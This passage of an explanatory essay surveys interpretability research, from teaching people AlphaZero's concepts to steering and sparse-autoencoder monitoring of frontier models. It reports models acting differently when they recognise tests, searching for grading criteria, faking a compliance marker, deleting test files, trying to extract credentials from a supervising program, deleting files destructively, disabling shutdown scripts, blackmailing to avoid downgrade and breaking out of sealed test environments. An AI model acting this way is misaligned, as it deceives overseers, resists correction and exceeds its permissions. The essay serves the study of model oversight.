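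The objection is strongest before anything has gone wrong, when an auditor wants to know about cases nobody has seen. No summary can list these cases, but a program can search for them, as CHIVE does for surprising behaviour. A similar program could search for inputs for which an explanation wrongly predicts the model's behaviour, and people would read only those inputs. It would still miss any exceptions that its prompts didn't trigger.

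### One question at a time

Ruthenis responds to the problem of length by arguing that nobody has to hold the whole explanation in mind. If it divides into clear modules, a person with one question could study only the relevant module.

A commenter on Gao's post doubts that this avoids the difficulty. To be certain of an answer to one question, a person has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model invalidates it, which takes knowledge of the whole model. The commenter used to be more optimistic about finding answers that are probably right, but now thinks this is hard in practice because some heads repair damage or push against the right answer. The commenter adds that anyone who settles for such answers is already doing something close to pragmatic interpretability.

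GPT-2 small gives a small-scale example of this difficulty. When Wang and colleagues disabled all of its name mover heads, other heads took over, so the model didn't need the name movers to complete the Mary sentences. Somebody who examined only the module containing the name movers would conclude that the model needs them, even if they described that module correctly, because the heads that took over are outside it.

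Modules therefore reduce how much a person must read only if the connections between them are few and known. Programmers can design software that way, but ordinary training does not require it of a neural network, although weight-sparse training encourages it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that a complete map would not be enough either, because biologists have mapped every neural connection in the worm *C. elegans* and still do not understand it in a meaningful way.

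Questions about a single output are still useful. A developer who asks why a model gave a particular wrong answer can change the suspected part, rerun the prompt and see whether the answer improves. Hidden structure matters less here because the developer is testing one case and doesn't need a guarantee about every other input.

### Teaching people the model's concepts

What a person can understand also depends on what they already know. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that people and machines divide the world into different concepts, and that people need new words for the machines' concepts. A word such as "house" replaces a long description and can be combined with other words. They also think a new word helps keep people from assuming that a machine's concept matches their own. Researchers found a "sentiment neuron" in a language model, and the familiar name encourages people to assume that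 it tracks what they mean by sentiment.

They consider the objection, which cites Sutton, that scale alone will close the gap as larger models come to understand the world more as people do. They reply that systems which surpass people will widen it, and give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which surprised top players and helped to win the game. However, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from AlphaZero's activations, although the program never saw a human game. A system trained without human examples can develop some ideas that people recognise and others that they don't.

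In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to teach people AlphaZero's unfamiliar concepts. They searched its activations for directions that distinguish the plans it chose from the plans it rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from examples, and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than human ones. According to the preprint, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the first filter removed 97.6% of the candidates and the second removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving under 2%.

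Four leading grandmasters then attempted chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves for those puzzles, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Puzzles in each test | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 12 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 12 | 25% | 42% |
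| 4 | 16 | 38% | 44% |

Altogether, the grandmasters solved 13 of 52 puzzles before the lessons and 24 of 52 afterwards. The sample is small, and the fourth player improved by only one puzzle. The second set of puzzles may also have been easier. Schut and colleagues compared a network taught the concepts with one trained on random positions, but they made no such comparison for people. On one concept, a grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move before the lesson and a different move on a new puzzle afterwards. The study is still the best evidence that people can learn something they did not know from a network's activations, but it needed some of the strongest players in the world, and each was taught only three or four concepts.

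Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose *agentic interpretability*, in which a language model teaches users about itself over a long conversation, keeping track of what they know and adapting its explanations accordingly. Users gradually get better at anticipating what the model will do. The paper's examples are hypothetical, such as a language-model version of AlphaZero that sets puzzles just beyond a player's ability.

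They admit that this may miss important behaviour and is a poor fit for models that might deceive their users. One possible remedy is to question a model while altering its activations and check whether its explanations stay consistent with the changes. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that the explanation is hard to reproduce because it depends on the path the conversation takes, and that a fluent explanation may not match the computation that produced the output.

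Kim and colleagues also concede that researchers can't easily improve such a teaching method automatically, because every trial involves a person whose responses are part of the method. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, can train overnight on billions of tokens. They suggest using language models as pupils where appropriate. If the models are good enough substitutes for people, researchers could use more compute to improve the method.

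### Checking without understanding

A person who understands an explanation can use it to answer questions it was not written for. Checking an explanation only requires finding out whether a particular claim is true, which can take much less work.

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) added a new word to the vocabulary of Gemma 3 4B. They adjusted only the numbers that represent the word, until asking for an answer described by that word produced a single sentence. When they asked Gemma for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack". "Give me a lack answer" makes no sense to a person, but it cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer from Gemini 2.5 Flash, a different Google model, from 37 sentences to 4.

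A program can do this check by counting sentences, without anyone knowing why "lack" works, and the check gets cheaper as compute does. Gemma's longer descriptions of its new words did better. Across seven simple concepts, using the description in place of the word produced 83% of the intended change on average, compared with 92% for the word itself. Steinhardt's proposal that assistants should make claims people can test relies on checks like these. Such checks are harder to devise for a claim like "this model has no hidden goal", because there is nothing obvious to count.

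"Lack" also shows a risk of using language models in place of human readers. Hewitt and colleagues call such words *machine-only synonyms* because they reliably change a model's behaviour in a way that doesn't match what they mean to people. If researchers rewarded an assistant for explanations that help another language model, the assistant might learn to write "lack", and its score would rise while people understood less. Paulo and Belrose found close agreement between people and language models, but nobody had trained the features or explanations to score well with those models.

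Real readers can guard against this without reading every explanation. By Asiaee's formula for the number of tests a score needs, about 740 randomly chosen explanations are enough to estimate, to within five percentage points, what share people can understand. The number is the same whether a program has written a thousand explanations or a billion, so this part of the human work need not grow with the model. But if only one explanation in 100,000 is dangerously misleading, a sample of 740 has a less than 1% chance of including one.

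## Which interpretability methods have developers used on frontier models?

Much of the public evidence about the interpretability methods developers use before releasing a model is in system cards, the reports on testing that they publish with new models. Anthropic's cards include sections on "white-box" analysis, which means examining a model's activations as well as its answers. Google DeepMind described some of its investigations in a December 2025 post, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4, but published it more than a year after releasing the model.

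| Model | Method | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | Steering | Did it behave well only because it recognised the tests? | Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Reading its reasoning, changing the prompt | Why did it sometimes block its own shutdown? | Its instructions conflicted |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | Reading training transcripts | Did it behave oddly or notice tests during training? | Some of both |
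| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Steering | Did recognising tests improve its behaviour? | Modestly, in some respects |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | SAE | Which training episodes need a closer look? | Several worrying ones, and some fixes to training |
| Mythos Preview | SAE, trained interpreter | Did it represent its aggressive actions as risky? | Often |
| Mythos Preview | Steering | What makes destructive actions more likely? | Pleasant emotions, and less caution |
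| Mythos Preview | Trained interpreter | How often did it recognise a test? | In at least 7.6% of its turns in one set of tests, usually without mentioning it |
| Mythos Preview | Linear probe | The same | Noisy |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Steering | Can it limit help with building rival models? | Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours |

None of these results came from a hand-traced circuit. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic used SAE features, vectors for emotions and character traits, steering, one linear probe and a trained interpreter that it calls an activation verbaliser. It sometimes used gradients to estimate which features most affected the output, but the interpretability section of the card contains no attribution graph. That section mentions a "guilt/refusal circuit", which Anthropic inferred from steering experiments rather than by tracing it.

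### Models that recognise tests

When Anthropic ran its alignment tests on Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved 0% of the time. According to Google DeepMind, the model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action in order to pass. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic responded by steering the model. In Nanda's account, they built a vector from the difference between its activations on prompts such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user". When they subtracted this vector during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to roughly 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of prompts, and SAEs did no better.

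Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* also discusses how the model's internal representations changed during training. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model's recognition of test scenarios "grew more salient during training". It also reports that the steered model was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models.

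Google DeepMind raises another possible explanation for the 8% figure but considers it unlikely. The vector might also contain something related to misbehaviour, so that subtracting it causes the misbehaviour instead of revealing it.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built three vectors from pairs of prompts, one each for recognising a test, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. It added a control by building vectors from sentences unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Suppressing the three test-related vectors made the model mention tests less often and moderately increased misaligned behaviour. The largest effect was on cooperation with people who wanted to misuse the model. Even so, the steered model misbehaved less than Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

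The control shows that not just any disturbance of the activations produces the effect. It doesn't rule out that the vectors themselves cause some misbehaviour, and the third vector is an obvious candidate. The blog Astral Codex Ten also points out that nobody knows whether the steering removed 1% of the model's awareness of tests or all of it, so the steered rate isn't necessarily the rate outside tests.

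Anthropic also tried to measure how often Mythos Preview recognised a test without mentioning it. It excluded scenarios that mentioned testing, then applied the trained interpreter to the point just before each reply. In 83.0% of turns, neither the interpreter's descriptions nor the model's own words showed awareness of being tested. Another 9.4% were ambiguous, and 7.6% showed awareness, mostly unspoken. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic employees' ordinary coding sessions showed awareness. This suggests that the interpreter does not report awareness indiscriminately, though Anthropic warns that false alarms might be more common in real conversations with higher stakes.

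Anthropic built a linear probe for the same concept using difference-in-means, the best detection method in the AxBench comparison. The probe agreed only weakly with the interpreter, and there was no record of what the model recognised to show which tool was wrong. Anthropic put the most trust in the cases that both tools flagged.

Anthropic later planned to steer a released model for a purpose unrelated to testing. According to the blogger Zvi in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic announced in Fable 5's card that in a narrow set of cases it would steer the model away from helping to develop frontier models, without telling the user. After a hostile reaction, Anthropic replaced this within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model.

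### Scanning training transcripts with an SAE

Mythos Preview was also the first model on which Anthropic monitored SAE features across training transcripts at large scale. Anthropic trained an SAE on one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and a program picked out features for concepts that researchers had listed in advance, such as deception and cheating on tasks. The program then flagged transcripts in which one of these features was active above the 99th percentile of a comparison set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and helped discard the uninteresting ones, such as those in which the model was only reading about deception. People read the most worrying groups.

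In one flagged episode, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the file system for its scoring criteria, which it eventually found. In another, the model had to delete some files but had no deletion tool because of a bug. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active while it considered emptying the files instead, which it then did. This solved the task, but Anthropic worried that rewarding the workaround would teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represented as moral ones.

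Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems that this monitoring had found, which is the clearest case in the card of interpretability affecting what a developer did. Anthropic reports no release decision that depended on the monitoring, and it never used the features as a training signal. Astral Codex Ten explains the danger of doing so using the example of a simpler tool, the linear probe. If training penalises a model for representing a concept in one direction, the model can learn to store the concept somewhere else.

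The monitoring uses computation to reduce how much people have to read, because they read only the final groups, however many transcripts the program scans. But Anthropic does not compare this method with a language model that reads only the transcripts, which might also have noticed a search for grading criteria.

The internal tools look more valuable when the model's text contains no warning. In one task, Anthropic told the model not to use macros. It used them anyway, then set an unused variable called No_macro_used to "True". Its written output never mentioned a grader, but the trained interpreter described the variable as a "compliance marker" meant for possible checkers. In another task, the model deleted a test file after Anthropic had told it not to modify test files. The interpreter described reasoning about a grader on about 10% of the tokens.

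In the second case, the SAE showed no feature for graders. Anthropic believed the interpreter's descriptions because they recurred on so many tokens, and suspected that the SAE's dictionary was too small to contain the feature. That is plausible, but trained interpreters do invent details, and Anthropic did not test whether the supposed reasoning about graders affected the model's behavior. The model also had instructions stating that its reward depended on the tests, so an interpreter could have guessed that grading was relevant.

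### A feature's label is not its function

One experiment in the card began when a user asked an early version of Mythos Preview to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model reported that it lacked the credentials, and the user replied, "But you did it before!" The model then searched the file system for credentials, read the code that handled them, and finally tried to extract them from the live memory of the program supervising it.

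During this search, an SAE feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off, peaking when the model suggested tools for copying raw memory. If the feature promotes risky behaviour, as its label suggests, turning it down should make the model safer and turning it up should make it more dangerous.

Anthropic tested this by steering the model with the feature at different strengths and generating many continuations of the session.

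| Change to the feature | Search for credentials | What the model did instead |
|---|---|---|
| Turned down | Less | Worked on the task by ordinary means, without considering the memory |
| Turned up moderately | Less | Stopped, described the task as unsafe and refused |

Half of the prediction was right. In some other settings, turning such a feature up a little made the bad behaviour more common, and turning it up further caused refusals.

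Anthropic thinks the feature represents both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. On this view, a small increase in the feature makes the action more salient to the model, and a large one triggers the refusal. As evidence, the company reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature were all negative and intense. The top three were "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", each with a similarity of only 0.13. That is well above the roughly 0.02 typical of random directions in a much smaller model, but it leaves most of the feature's direction unexplained.

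Astral Codex Ten gives a different account, in which blocking the features for security risk and unsafe code made the model more aggressive because it could no longer think "This is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it." Anthropic's interpretability section does not report this result, and in the credential search, suppressing the feature reduced the aggressive behaviour. The blog's explanation does fit the other half of the experiment, in which raising the feature led to refusal.

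A label summarises the texts on which a feature is active. A feature for risky code could be active because the model is about to write some, because it has recognised some, or both. This ambiguity does little harm when the feature only serves as an alarm, as in the scan of training transcripts. But a developer who wants to make a model safer by removing a feature cannot tell from the label what effect that will have, and has to change the feature at several strengths and in several situations and measure what happens.

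Steering with emotion vectors had similarly surprising effects. Anthropic took real sessions in which the model had acted destructively without permission, such as by deleting files the user hadn't mentioned, and cut each one off just before the act. It then had the model continue many times under different kinds of steering. Vectors for "peaceful" and "relaxed" made destructive acts more likely, because the model spent less time deliberating. Vectors for frustration and paranoia made them less likely, as did vectors for caution and perfectionism.

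Yet in an earlier Anthropic experiment that Astral Codex Ten describes, strengthening a "calm" vector made a model less likely to blackmail someone who planned to downgrade it. So a developer who kept a model calm at all times might reduce blackmail but cause the model to delete more files.

In the same investigation, Anthropic tried to explain why training had made some bad behaviours more common, especially cheating on tasks and taking more initiative than the user wanted. It compared the base model with the trained one but had little success tracing the changes to internal representations, partly because a feature's effect often changed during training. A text search of the training data for key phrases and commands from the bad behaviour did explain some of the changes. The results suggested that training had directly rewarded very similar actions.

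### Google DeepMind's pragmatic turn

Google DeepMind had recommended this kind of simplicity four months earlier. In December 2025, its interpretability team announced that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to solving specific problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI. The team explained that ambitious work, including its own, had made disappointing progress, and that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and act as agents. It added that models had begun to show behaviour worth studying, such as recognising when they are being tested, so researchers could try out safety methods on real examples.

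The team still thinks complete reverse-engineering is one reasonable bet, but it wants researchers to judge that work by its results on tasks. The team spent much of 2024 reducing the reconstruction error of SAEs and felt it had learned little, because nobody knew what a given error meant for practical use.

The team instead recommends choosing a *proxy task*, an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards a larger goal. If the goal is to stop future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a current model. Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and develop something more complex only when those fail. Which methods are simple depends on the tools available, and the team says that anyone who already has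 trained transcoders should use attribution graphs routinely.

The team gives the example of a test in which Gemini 2.5 Pro solved maths problems and was warned that it would soon be shut down. The model could disable the shutdown script, and sometimes did, even when the researchers had asked it to allow the shutdown. This looked like self-preservation, but the team read its reasoning and found that the model was confused because it couldn't both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When the researchers made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they did not examine its activations.

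That explanation may not apply to other models. The team mentions that the research group Palisade found that some of OpenAI's Codex models still occasionally resisted shutdown after the same clarification. The team could not examine those models, so it could only speculate about why.

Several people have objected to the pragmatic approach:

- **It could miss breakthroughs.** A commenter on the post argues that open-ended curiosity drives important science, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories. The team replies that this "might be true" and that its own members disagree about the balance. It still expects too many researchers to choose curiosity-driven work, because they enjoy it.
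- **The measure could replace the goal.** The team raises this one itself. A lie detector that catches only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now" would do well on a benchmark and miss strategic deception.
- **It could crowd out understanding.** Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (May 2026), argues that interpretability methods take extra effort but have to beat simpler methods that don't. The research that survives is then whatever improved a score, whether or not anyone learned something about the model.

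Yogesh argues that the natural language autoencoder, for example, is too opaque to explain a mechanism and too prone to false claims to serve as a monitor. The first criticism is fair, but the second is too strong, given how much such a tool helped in the audit of Haiku.

The post partly supports the first and third objections. Its main example of pragmatic work is Lindsey's steering of Sonnet 4.5, which began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. The steered model blackmailed more, but the project had not started from a proxy task. The team reports that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful for checking a result at the end but is wary of focusing on them earlier. It attributes his group's success partly to unusually good judgement and early access to new models, which most researchers lack.

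The advice to start simple also doesn't fit well with the bitter lesson. A steering vector takes a few runs of the model to make and hardly improves with more compute. Yet it worked better than SAEs, which had used vast amounts of compute, at least for a concept that someone had already named.

### Amodei's "MRI for AI"

In April 2025, seven months before Google DeepMind's announcement, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei was much more optimistic about a general method. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he wrote that he wanted a "brain scan" that would be highly likely to find a wide range of problems in a model, including tendencies to lie or seek power and weaknesses that jailbreaks could exploit. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become such an "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems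 by 2027.

Amodei thought this was urgent because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He acknowledged that researchers had found only a small number of circuits, by hand, and he expected a model to contain millions. Anthropic was working on ways to automate the search.

In August 2025, Potts wrote that he still had no safety success story. He thought most gains in safety had come from testing models' behaviour, adjusting their training and designing software well. Less than two months later, the work on Sonnet 4.5 came close to being one. Anthropic's alignment tests had stopped working, and researchers partly repaired them by working with the model's activations. Google DeepMind praises the result but classes it as using a model's internals for control, not as interpretability, because nobody needed to understand how the model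 recognised tests.

Anthropic has continued to develop new methods. In July 2026 it released the *Jacobian lens*, which uses gradients to find out which words an activation makes the model more likely to say. As Astral Codex Ten explains it, researchers measure how a small change to each number in a middle layer affects the model's tendency to produce a given word, then average the result over about a thousand prompts. For the word "France", this amounts to

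direction for "France" = average over prompts of [gradient of the score for "France" with respect to the activation]

Averaging over prompts on many subjects removes accidental links that a single prompt could introduce. For example, in a British text about the Napoleonic Wars, the idea of an enemy also makes "France" more likely.

The Decoder's *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* reports that the lens picks out a small set of patterns, called the J-space, which play a different role from the rest of Claude's processing. Anthropic compares it to the central working memory that some theories of human consciousness propose. When researchers ask Claude what it is thinking about, it names concepts that are active there, and if they insert another concept, it names that one instead. When they ask for the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower, "France" becomes active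 before Claude answers, and replacing it with "China" changes the answer to China's currency.

The last experiment resembles the one in which Lindsey and colleagues swapped Texas for California. The lens doesn't require a transcoder, but it does not show how the model inferred the country from the tower. Each of its directions corresponds to a word the model can produce, so it also has no direction for a concept that lacks a word.

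Amodei's bet can't be settled before 2030, but his company's 2027 goal is close. The work on Mythos Preview showed that internal tools can find some problems that aren't visible in the text. But a dictionary apparently lacked an important feature and an interpreter sometimes produced made-up output, and tools with those faults do not reliably detect most problems.

Anthropic changed its assessment of its models in 2026 because of their behaviour. In July, the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk from Fable 5 as "very low". In the September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised this to "low" because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. It kept that rating later that month in the *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5. The Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November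 2026) that Anthropic and other developers had disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations from test environments that should have been sealed off. For Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, Anthropic extended its testing and added new kinds of evaluation.
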